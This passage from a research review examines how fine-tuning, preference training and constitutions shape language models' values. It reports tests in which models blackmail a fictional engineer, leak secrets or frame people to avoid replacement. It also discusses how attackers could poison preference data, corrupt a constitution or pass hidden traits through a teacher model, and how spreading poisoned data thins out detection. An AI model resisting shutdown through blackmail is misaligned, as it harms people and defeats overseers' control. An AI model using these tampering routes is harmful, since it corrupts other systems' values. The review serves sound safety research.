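Bhatia and colleagues tracked the values of Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion through post-training. They compared SFT on two public datasets. WildChat supplied about 256,000 examples from real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot. Alpaca supplied about 47,000 instructions with answers written by an older OpenAI model. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and neither is meant to teach values.

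The test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability of each stance (support, oppose or neutral). Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%.

Let $v_t(s)$ be the average probability of stance $s$ on some topic at step $t$ of training. The drift magnitude between the start $t$ and the end $t'$ of a stage is

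$$M_s = v_{t'}(s) - v_t(s).$$

The drift time is the fraction of the stage's steps that pass before $v(s)$ comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value.

In the smaller Llama, SFT on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38. The drift time was 0.09, meaning the model got close to its peak neutrality in the first 9% of the run, after roughly 69,000 examples. The change could have been faster, because the team saved a checkpoint only every 500 steps, or about 8% of the run.

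SFT on Alpaca instead raised the same model's support for immigration by 0.15 and its neutrality by only 0.01. Both results match the training data. Of the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca. The team examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% resembled refusals. Much of the model's neutrality on immigration therefore probably came from GPT-3.5's habit of declining to answer, rather than from a position anyone had chosen.

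### The value gap in preference data

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs each. They used PPO, DPO and simple preference optimization (SimPO). SimPO works like DPO but has no reference model. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token and trains the model to score the preferred response above the rejected one by a fixed margin.

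The researchers conclude that preference training rarely changes the values set by SFT, and they attribute this to a small "value gap" in the data. They measure the gap as the distance between the two responses in a pair, based on each response's probabilities for the three stances. The distance is 0 if the two responses have the same stance and about 1.41 if one fully supports the topic and the other fully opposes it. Most pairs in both datasets have a distance close to 0. The preferred response usually differs from the other in length, tone or style.

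The formulas for PPO's reward model and for DPO show why this matters, since both depend only on the difference between two scores. Suppose a response's score is $a\,s + b\,z$, where $s$ is its stance, $z$ is its style, and $a$ and $b$ are weights that training has to learn. The difference within a pair is then

$$a\,(s_w - s_l) + b\,(z_w - z_l).$$

If both responses have the same stance, the first term is zero, so the pair provides no information about $a$, even if its label is swapped. Random labelling errors in a dataset like this should therefore barely affect the model's stances.

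To widen the gap, the team had a Qwen model write a supportive and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. They made two versions of the dataset with identical text, one marking the supportive response as preferred and the other marking the opposing one. Comparing the two shows the effect of reversing every preference label. The table gives the change in the probability of the preferred stance for the smaller Llama after SFT on WildChat.

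| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Climate action | Support | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.02 |

When the gap was wide, DPO overrode what the model had learned in SFT. PPO hardly changed it, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the penalty for drifting from the SFT model. A weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. However, DPO's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, which could explain part of the difference.

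PPO also changed values much more in models that had started from Alpaca. When the opposing responses were preferred, it raised opposition by 0.37 on immigration, 0.42 on climate action and 0.54 on progressive economic policy. All three shifts were larger than DPO's. The paper reports identical drift magnitudes for a Llama and a Qwen model in these results, probably because of a copying error, so the evidence may come from only one model. It still gives reason to doubt that PPO reliably protects the values set by SFT.

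### Ordinary preference data can matter too

The team's own results suggest that "rarely" is too strong even for standard data. On UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, for immigration by 0.18 and for abortion by 0.11. PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20, and DPO's largest change on these three topics was 0.13. By comparison, SFT on Alpaca raised the smaller Llama's support for immigration by 0.15, which Bhatia and colleagues count as SFT setting a value. The preference-training shifts mostly went from neutral to supportive, so they strengthened a leaning rather than reversing one.

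Refusal can change much more. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters using SFT that included safety examples, then DPO on UltraFeedback. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32 points during DPO. UltraFeedback rates responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, but not for harmlessness. A dataset can therefore have a small gap in political stance and still push a model steadily towards complying with harmful requests.

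An attacker who wants to change a model's view of immigration can write preference pairs whose responses take opposite sides, and would have no reason to tamper with pairs that differ only in tone. The small effect of ordinary preference data therefore suggests that careless labelling does little harm, but it is weak evidence about deliberate tampering. In the synthetic experiment, Bhatia and colleagues used only pairs with a wide gap between the responses, so their result does not show how many such pairs a large ordinary dataset would have to contain before the model's values changed noticeably.

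A wide gap between preferred and rejected responses is also not always enough to change a model's behavior. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to teach refusal to a small Brazilian-Portuguese model. In one, the model learned to separate the preferred responses from the rejected ones almost perfectly, yet it refused none of 16 harmful test prompts. DPO compares two finished responses, but the model's own answer depends heavily on how it starts. If the model nearly always starts by complying, it may never produce the refusal it has learned to score higher.

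### Safety behaviour in larger pipelines

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports a similar pattern in commercial models. The team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the released models. The tests covered dilemmas about an AI's own conduct, refusal of harmful and harmless requests, and cheating on a programming task, and the team also ran 50,000 real user prompts. The SFT-only models scored much like the released ones throughout.

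Google DeepMind did not expect this result and does not extend the claim to other model families or later versions of Gemini. The result also comes from training in which the later stages worked as intended. If SFT has already taught the behaviour that reinforcement learning rewards, there will be little left for it to change, but a reward for quite different behaviour could still have a large effect.

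In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) seems to account for nearly all of the drop in unsafe answers. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter versions that the Olmo team released after each training stage. On one set of harmful requests, the pretrained model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. SFT cut this to 3.0% in the version that answers without reasoning first. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then raised the rate, and reinforcement learning lowered it again, to 3.9% in the finished model.

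The Olmo team also released models trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, without SFT or DPO. Their rates ranged from 10.3%, for a model rewarded for following instructions, to 55.7%, for one trained on general tasks. Models trained this way can therefore differ widely in safety, but the 45-point range cannot be attributed to the rewards alone because the models' training data also differed.

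### Five orders of training

Most pipelines run the stages in a fixed order, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a method from the effect of its position. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the order of SFT, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that, like Olmo 3's method, compares each answer with others the model gives to the same prompt.

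The data came from American opinion surveys. The team picked questions on which two groups had different majority answers, such as Democrats and Republicans, or people with more and less education. They trained on 25 rewordings of half the questions and kept the other half for testing. The share of examples with the first group's answer, $p$, ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the trained model agrees with the first group on $n_1$ questions and the second on $n_2$, its agreement score is

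$$A(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}.$$

Amplification is how much further the model leans than its data. It equals $A(p)-p$ when $p$ is above 0.5 and $p-A(p)$ when $p$ is below 0.5. For example, if a model is trained on data that are 70% Democratic and then gives the Democratic answer on 85% of questions, its amplification is 15 points.

In the amplification tests, every stage before the last used balanced data. The table shows averages over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three pairs of groups. The final column comes from a separate test on party, in which every stage before the last used the same tilted data. The team then tried all eleven mixtures in the last stage to see whether any would restore an even balance.

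| Stages, in order | Amplification, questions covered in training | Amplification, new questions | Starting points never rebalanced, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 | 0 (after a second SFT) |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 | At most 2 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 | At most 2 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 | 4 to 8, depending on the model |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 | 0 to 7, depending on the model |

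Training on some political questions changed the SFT models' answers to others, even where amplification was negative. The training data in these averages were 25 points away from balance, and the SFT models leaned by about 40 points on covered questions and 20 points on new ones.

Liu and colleagues agree with Bhatia and colleagues that SFT follows its data closely and that DPO tends to keep some of what the model learned earlier. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data removed any existing lean, while DPO on balanced data left it almost unchanged. DPO removed a strong lean only when a clear majority of the answers in its data opposed that lean.

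The two papers' results on DPO seem to conflict, since DPO shifted values as much as SFT in these tests. Most of the difference is explained by the value gap between the paired answers, which was wide by design because every DPO pair set one group's answer against the other's. SFT's ability to erase earlier leanings may also come partly from its learning rate, which was 40 times that of DPO and GRPO.

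GRPO was weaker for a different reason. As with Olmo 3's method, the model learns nothing from a prompt when all its sampled answers earn the same reward. If a model gives the opposing answer 1% of the time, about 92% of its groups of eight sampled answers will not contain it. DPO makes this worse by leaving the model very confident, which may be why GRPO had the least effect when it came after DPO. This GRPO had no penalty for drifting from an earlier model, unlike Bhatia and colleagues' PPO, so such a penalty cannot explain why it was weaker.

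Part of the amplification comes from the main score, which counts only a model's top choice. A model that assigns 70% probability to the Democratic answer on every question is therefore scored as choosing it every time. When the score used the full probabilities, amplification shrank, most of all for SFT, but did not disappear. It largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, although they still leaned towards whichever group was more common in the data.

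Later training can also mask the effect of a corrupted SFT stage on a model's final score without fully removing it. The team took Llama models that leaned Democratic after two stages of training and partly undid the second stage by scaling down its changes to the parameters. Of the answers that had matched the Democratic majority, 59% switched to the Republican one if the first stage had taught a Republican lean, compared with 1% if it had taught a Democratic lean. This is consistent with Ji and colleagues' work on elasticity.

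Liu and colleagues also trained smaller models on the tilted models' answers to 5,000 questions on mathematics, general knowledge or common sense. In every combination they tested, the smaller models picked up some of the political, educational or religious lean.

### Removing one stage at a time

A more direct way to find out what a stage did is to train the model again without it. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of a stage $S$ as

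$$\tau_S = \gamma(\theta) - \gamma(\theta_{-S}),$$

where $\gamma$ is any score of the model's behaviour, $\theta$ is the finished model and $\theta_{-S}$ is the model that would have resulted if $S$ had never happened. In a pipeline of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, a developer can find the effect of DPO by going back to the checkpoint saved after SFT and running reinforcement learning from there. The difference between the two finished models is the effect of DPO, including any influence it had on how the model learned afterwards.

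Measuring a stage's effect by retraining takes more compute the earlier the stage is, because every later stage has to run again. Zhang and colleagues therefore built an estimator that needs no retraining. It records how each training step changed the parameters, approximates how that change propagated through later steps, and adds up the results.

The estimates were checked against real retraining on four kinds of classifier, each trained in three stages. For a model that detects toxic comments, the correlations were 0.86, 0.98 and 0.97 for the first, second and third stages. For a model that identifies hair colour in photographs, they were 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84. The estimator's worst-case error grows exponentially with the number of steps from the start of a stage to the end of training, so early stages are generally the hardest to assess. These include pretraining, which is also the most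 expensive stage to repeat.

The method can identify which parts of training caused a fault. The toxicity model had learned to associate mentions of race, gender and religion with toxicity. Zhang and colleagues split its training into ten parts and estimated how much each had contributed to this association. Retraining without the three parts that had contributed most weakened the association, and retraining without the two that had counteracted it strengthened it. In a separate test on images, the method was worse at finding poisoned data when the team spread the data evenly across the training run, which an attacker could easily do.

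None of these tests involved the values of a chat model. Leaving SFT out of a chat model's training would also give results that are hard to interpret. Before SFT, the models in Liu and colleagues' experiments chose whichever option came first on at least 94.9% of the survey questions, so comparing them with the finished models would mostly measure whether they could follow the survey's format.

### Why the effects of stages need not add up

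Zhang and colleagues' estimator approximates the total effect by adding up the effects of individual steps, but whole stages can overlap or depend on one another. The figures below are invented.

| Stages included | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| SFT and preference training | 95% |
| SFT only | 93% |
| Preference training only | 90% |
| Neither | 20% |

Removing supervised fine-tuning lowers the refusal rate by 5 points, removing preference training lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 75. A developer who tested one stage at a time might decide that neither needs much protection, even though the model would be unsafe without at least one of them.

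Lu and colleagues found an interaction between training stages. They made several copies of a partly pretrained model and finished pretraining each on a different 500 million tokens. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got safety text that described harmful requests and criticised unsafe answers to them. After identical SFT, the two copies refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate. Identical DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web copy and 24.0 points in the safety copy. If the effects of the stages simply added up, both rates would have fallen by the same amount.

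The same happened when the team replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task. The web copy lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety copy lost 6.1, although both learned the task equally well. The safety text also worked better when it came last. During DPO, the model lost 50.7 points on one test of refusal when more web text followed the safety text, and 34.8 points when the safety text followed the web text.

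A fault in the last part of pretraining could therefore pass every check after SFT and appear only during preference training. The effect may be small in large models, though, since it fell from 9.1 points to about 0.5 when the same 500 million tokens followed 4 trillion tokens of earlier training instead of 49 billion. The copy trained on the safety text also refused more harmless requests, so the text had preserved a general reluctance to answer more than an ability to recognise harm.

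Removing data can also have a different effect from replacing it, even within one stage. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) investigates why filtering bad examples out of SFT data often fails to remove a behaviour. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of Olmo 3's SFT prompts, using responses either from Gemini 3.1 Pro or from the models that wrote Olmo 3's data. The trained model often doubted that the year was 2026 when it had learned from the Gemini responses, but not when it had learned from the others.

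The team then replaced Gemini's responses with Olmo 3's for only the 734 prompts where either response mentioned a date, and this removed the doubt. Dropping those prompts instead had almost no effect, apparently because the remaining Gemini responses were enough to teach it. Blackmail in a contrived test scenario followed the same pattern when the team replaced the responses to 540 role-play prompts or dropped those prompts. Blackmail also rose when the team used Gemini's responses for 89 safety prompts, less than 1% of the data, and Olmo 3's for the rest. Since tampering usually replaces good data with bad, a test that only deletes data could badly underestimate the effect of a small part of an SFT dataset.

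## Experiments that change the constitution or the data written from it

Corrupted example conversations affect a model through one stage of training, but a corrupted constitution can affect it through several, because developers use the same document to write training data and to grade answers.

### How one document reaches several stages

The approach goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from Anthropic. Its method starts with a model that already follows instructions. The model answers a prompt, then follows one written instruction to point out anything harmful in its answer and another to rewrite the answer without the harm. Each pair of instructions forms a "principle". The developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.

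A current example is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company wrote for its general-access models. It is more than 35,000 tokens long (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Before Anthropic published it, a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a document, learned in training, that described the model's values. Anthropic uses the constitution to produce synthetic data and to rank responses (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*).

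Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) show in *It's Just a Small Weapon* how much a single document can affect a model. They wrote short constitutions of five rules and used each one in three ways to train gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

| Use of the constitution | Kind of training | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Source of documents | Predicting text | Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents that describe the rules in various settings |
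| Guide for example responses | SFT | gpt-oss-20b answered questions with the constitution in its instructions, and a filter kept the answers that followed it |
| Standard for grading | Reinforcement learning | Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each new answer against the constitution |

An error in the rules would therefore enter the documents, the example responses and the rewards, which would be consistent with one another.

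The first use also produces far more text than the constitution contains. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's process. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divides them into several thousand subtypes. It drafts documents of each subtype with the constitution in its prompt, and a new instance of Claude, which also sees the constitution, rewrites each draft. With some fictional stories included, the documents came to over 300 million tokens. If the constitution was then about as long as the published one, that is more than 8,000 tokens of training text for each token of the constitution. A person can read the constitution in a few hours, but not all the documents, so a bad edit is easiest to catch in the constitution, as long as reviewers see the version that the pipeline uses.

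### Identical fine-tuning, different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained a model on synthetic documents about its spec before fine-tuning it on example conversations. They changed only the documents. For a simple test, they wrote two specs for a model that prefers certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec attributed these preferences to a belief in affordable, accessible goods, and the other to a liking for American culture.

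The team trained two copies of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about a different spec, then gave both SFT on the same conversations expressing the cheese preferences. When asked about subjects unrelated to cheese, the first model preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The SFT data were identical, so the difference must come from the documents. Models trained on the documents without the cheese SFT showed the values less strongly, which suggests that the documents changed how the models generalized from the conversations.

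Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and found a less consistent effect. They separated two ways in which documents could work: pushing the model towards a value directly, or changing what it learns from the cheese conversations. Let $T(d,c)$ be how often a model expresses the value, where $d$ is 1 if it trained on the documents and 0 if not, and $c$ is the same for the cheese conversations. The size of the second effect is

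$$I = \big[T(1,1)-T(0,1)\big]-\big[T(1,0)-T(0,0)\big].$$

If the documents add the same amount with and without the conversations, $I$ is zero.

| Model | $I$ for affordability | $I$ for pro-American views |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | 0.160 |
| Gemma | 0.115 | 0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | 0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | 0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.199 | 0.010 |
| Granite | 0.084 | 0.062 |

Six of the twelve values are clearly above zero, Gemma's 0.043 is only just above it, and the other five could be due to chance. Llama shows a strong effect for pro-American views and none for affordability, while Nemo shows the reverse. The replication was not exact, because some of the original data were unavailable and Baines and colleagues trained each version only once.

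They found stronger evidence that the documents change the models' values directly. Three of the models, after training on the pro-American documents, expressed stronger pro-American views without the cheese conversations than with them. Corruption is still a concern, because a direct effect also changes the model's values. But the results were inconsistent, so an attacker could not easily predict how an altered spec would affect a given model.

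### Agents facing replacement

Li and colleagues also tried a more serious spec, intended to reduce agentic misalignment, or harmful actions by an AI using tools on its own. In their test, a model handling a company's email discovers that it may be replaced, and can try to prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The spec explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each example conversation is a single question and answer, so the test is very different from the training.

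| Training on the spec | Misaligned, Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same examples | 5% | 7% |

If the documents stopped working but the examples remained, the misalignment rate would rise by 43 points in Qwen2.5 and 7 in Qwen3. If both stopped working, as they might if the spec were faulty, it would rise by 63 points in Qwen2.5 and 47 in Qwen3. The documents mattered most when there were few examples. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 reached nearly zero misalignment without the documents.

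These figures probably overstate how much of the effect would remain after a normal training pipeline. A member of the *Model Spec Midtraining* team explained on the forum LessWrong that the agentic tests used models that had already learned to act as assistants. The models were therefore trained on the documents after most of the post-training that might have weakened the documents' effect.

Kutasov and colleagues worked with Anthropic's own models. Claude 4 had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down, and they concluded that its safety training had covered too few situations in which it used tools. They trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that follow it. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The rate kept falling as they added text, up to the largest amount tested, about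 350 million tokens.

The team then checked whether the effect survives reinforcement learning. They took four versions of a small Claude model. One had only ordinary SFT, and the other three had first been trained on documents about the constitution. All four then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. The three versions trained on the documents kept their advantage throughout, and their behaviour continued to improve.

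This was a fairly easy test of persistence, because the rewards favoured the same behaviour as the constitution. In a harder test, Khursheed and colleagues took models trained on their constitutions, which forbid helping with serious harm, and rewarded them for answering harmful requests written in an unusual style. After 60 steps, these models gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original gpt-oss-20b after the same training. After 120 steps, the rates were about equal. When the team also rewarded the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%. A sound constitution slowed the damage from a bad reward but did not prevent it, at least when the bad reward applied to half of the training batch.

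### The step that rewrites responses

The constitution can also change behaviour through the example responses. Kutasov and colleagues built a set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. Claude drafts and improves the user's message, then writes a response under instructions to follow the constitution. Finally, Claude reviews the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites the response to fit it better.

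The team left out one step at a time, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the resulting data, and measured how often it misbehaved in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes. The rate was 2% without the step that improves the user's message and 19% without the step that rewrites the response. The team calls the second result a 19-fold difference from the full procedure, whose rate would then be about 1%.

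The model's rate was about 22% before this kind of training, so training on the conversations without the rewriting barely lowered it. The experiment does not show what would happen if Claude rewrote the responses to fit a harmful constitution, but the rate might rise well above 22%. The model that does the rewriting could also pass on hidden traits of its own.

In another experiment, the team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI has a chance to do something unethical and never takes it. Misalignment fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an extra paragraph in the instructions, asking the model to think about its ethical role, be open and respect rules. They removed the paragraph before training, and this time the rate fell to about 3%. The important difference between the two datasets was in how the AI explained its choices. It behaves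 well in every transcript in both, so a reviewer who checked only its actions would not have recognised that the first dataset was weaker.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar view of rewriting in a research update from June 2026. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on data written from a short list of desirable traits, and recommends saving the most capable models for critiquing and rewriting responses. The team did not test this by removing steps one at a time.

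The same project accidentally trained a model to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The traits document called for "appropriate agency", so the team wrote examples in which the model asks for clarification when a question is unclear. The document was fine and each example was reasonable by itself, but too many examples did the same thing, which nobody could see by checking them individually. The team now has a language model read batches of examples together and look for patterns that recur too often.

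### Rules with and without reasons

Developers disagree about whether a constitution should mainly state firm rules or explain the values behind them. Li and colleagues compared three versions of a constitution with the same five core rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the reasons for each rule, and the third instead added detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. The team used equal amounts of training data for each version.

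Both longer specs led to less misalignment than the plain rules. The team also measured "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets one of its safety rules to justify a harmful action.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

This is close to an experiment on deleting the explanations from a spec. Deleting them would leave every rule in place, and a reviewer might see only a shorter, clearer document. In this test, that edit would have raised policy misuse from 2% to 20% in one model and from 0% to 6% in the other.

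Khursheed and colleagues found much less difference. One of their constitutions gave no reasons for its five rules. A second told the model to follow the rules because the constitution assigned them. A third used the rule to favour America to justify the other four, arguing, for instance, that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI to be safe. When asked to explain a choice, the trained models cited the reasons they had learned, but they behaved similarly to one another, both before and after the team rewarded them for harmful answers.

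The same study often found reasoning that resembles policy misuse. After the harmful rewards, 92% of the harmful answers from the models trained on a constitution included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a makeshift knife is "just a small weapon". The same was true of 34% of the harmful answers from the original gpt-oss-20b. Giving reasons for the rules did not make such arguments less common.

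The quality of the reasons could explain much of the conflict. Li and colleagues gave each rule a substantial explanation of its purpose, while Khursheed and colleagues appealed to national advantage, which is an odd basis for honesty or for avoiding harm. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each constitution before the harmful rewards, so they could have missed a modest effect. Deleting reasons can clearly matter, but a developer cannot assume that every reason will protect a rule.

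### When later data disagree with the documents

A fairly small amount of correct data later in training can override a fault that affects only the documents written from a constitution. Baines and colleagues tested this in a fictional world where an AI clerk chooses crews for trading voyages. In one set of documents, clerks follow a charter that shares out work by fixed rules and ignores cost. In the other, they choose the cheapest crew. The team trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens from each set. They then used SFT to train both copies on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price lead to the same choice.

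| Documents | SFT examples | Choices that follow the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All fit both motives | 90% |
| Lowest price | All fit both motives | 92% |
| Charter | 2% favour the lowest price | 13% |
| Lowest price | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

When the examples did not make the motive clear, swapping one set of documents for the other almost completely reversed the model's choices. But 164 examples that clearly favoured the other motive undid most of the documents' effect. In conversation, the charter-trained model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

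The documents also had less influence when reinforcement learning replaced SFT. In a different model, they raised charter-following by 34 points after SFT on the ambiguous examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted phrases from the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

Baines and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern when they repeated Li and colleagues' agentic tests. They replaced 2% of the example responses, about 200, with responses that went against the spec. In Qwen2.5, misalignment rose from 6% to 31% for the model that had trained on documents about the spec, and reached 65% for the model that had not. When they replaced 20% of the responses, the model trained on the documents reached 67%, the same as before any training on the spec, though it still did better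 than the model without them. Qwen3 was less sensitive. Data that has nothing to do with a value can also weaken it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), training on documents about compassion for animals no longer gave an advantage after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction-tuning.

These results suggest that an error in the constitution is more dangerous than an error only in the documents written from it. Correct example responses will contradict an error that is only in the documents, and a few hundred may be enough to correct it. If the error is in the constitution, the example responses will probably contain it too, and later training may never contradict it.

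### From lost benefits to active harm

The gains from a good constitution show what a developer would lose if it stopped working. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, for instance, replacing the documents with irrelevant text should return the blackmail rate to about 65%. The gains don't show how much worse a harmful constitution would make the model, and that effect could be larger or smaller.

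A few studies have trained models on constitutions that are harmful by design. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote 11 constitutions of about ten sentences each and used them to train small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Most describe a personality, such as a sarcastic or poetic one. The "flourishing" constitution describes a model that does what is best for humanity, and the "misalignment" constitution describes one that disguises harmful advice as help. The training procedure was the same for all 11.

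The team measured the models' preferences by letting them choose between pairs of traits and having another model judge from their responses which trait they had chosen. The misalignment constitution made models more argumentative and less remorseful, roughly the opposite of what the kind constitutions did. It also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods.

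| Model | TruthfulQA before | After "flourishing" | After "misalignment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9% | 42.9% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.7% | 47.9% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 44.5% | 35.8% |

The harmful constitution changed this score much more than the good one did. Part of the fall may come from a loss of ability, since Llama's score on a general knowledge test also dropped, from 67.4% to 53.9%. But Qwen's score on that test barely changed, so lost knowledge cannot explain the whole effect. The harmful constitution contains explicit instructions to give misleading answers, and the models seem to have learned to follow them.

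Fang, Luo and colleagues also inverted a constitution in *Reverse Constitutional AI* (2026). A judge model's harm score for Llama 3 8B rose by 77.3% on the dimension covering illegal and unethical advice. Both studies used small models and openly harmful documents. No published study appears to have made a small, harmful change to a full-length constitution and followed it through a complete training pipeline.

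Khursheed and colleagues come closest, because two of their five rules are arbitrary preferences of the kind someone might slip into a longer document. One favours six listed cheeses and the other favours America. Before training, gpt-oss-20b rarely chose the listed cheeses or American companies. After all three kinds of training, it almost always did. The preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived later reinforcement learning, while the preference for America often faded.

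Removing a rule had less effect. The team trained another model on a constitution without the rule against harm, and it resisted the harmful rewards about as well as the models trained with the rule. The original gpt-oss-20b already refused ordinary harmful requests, so training on the rule may have changed little. Adding a rule that requires new behavior may therefore be more dangerous than omitting one the model already follows.

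For documents alone, the evidence suggests that bad text harms a model less than good text helps it. When Tice and colleagues added examples of AI behaviour throughout pretraining, the bad ones had a much smaller effect than the good ones. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. One copy trained on about 340 million tokens of good examples and another on the same amount of bad ones. Both then learned to reason through SFT and reinforcement learning, with no safety training.

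On questions similar to the documents, the copies still differed in the expected direction. In more realistic conversations, the two behaved about equally well, and on most tests at least as well as a copy trained on neither. In tests with tools, all three performed about the same on average. OpenAI suggests that reading about misbehaviour of any kind may make the subject more prominent to a model, which could help it learn good behaviour later.

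Bad documents can still sometimes do harm. Anthropic found in 2025 that documents merely discussing whether Claude exploits flaws in its rewards could make it do so more or less often. The OpenAI test also left out what makes a constitution powerful, because its documents were stories and articles about AI in general, and its later examples and rewards came from other sources. A harmful constitution could shape the documents, examples and rewards together, so the weak effect of bad documents alone is little reason to leave a constitution unprotected.

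## Experiments with data-writing models that carry a hidden trait

Language models wrote most of the documents and example responses in the constitution experiments, and sometimes rewrote them. Such a model can pass its own traits to a model trained on its text, even if the constitution is sound and the text never mentions those traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it in the title of their paper, *Subliminal Learning*. They call the model that writes the data the teacher and the model trained on it the student.

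### A preference learned from numbers

In their best-known experiment, Cloud and colleagues use a system prompt to tell the teacher that it loves a certain animal. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers, and a filter discards any reply containing anything other than numbers and separators. The student is a copy of the same model without the system prompt. After SFT on the remaining lists, it names the teacher's favourite animal much more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5-7B. They also passed on misalignment through worked solutions to mathematics problems.

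In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the animal experiment with 10,000 examples per dataset. With Qwen's standard system prompt and the best training settings, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

How strongly a trait transfers is hard to predict. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) found transfer in every task they tried, including lists of people's names and summaries of news stories. But in the summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, while a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all.

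### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that if the student and teacher start from the same parameters, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. The argument is short for a squared-error loss. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting parameters and $\theta_0+d$ the teacher's, with $d$ small. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $Jd$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that reduces this difference moves the student by

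$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d^{\top}\Delta = \eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

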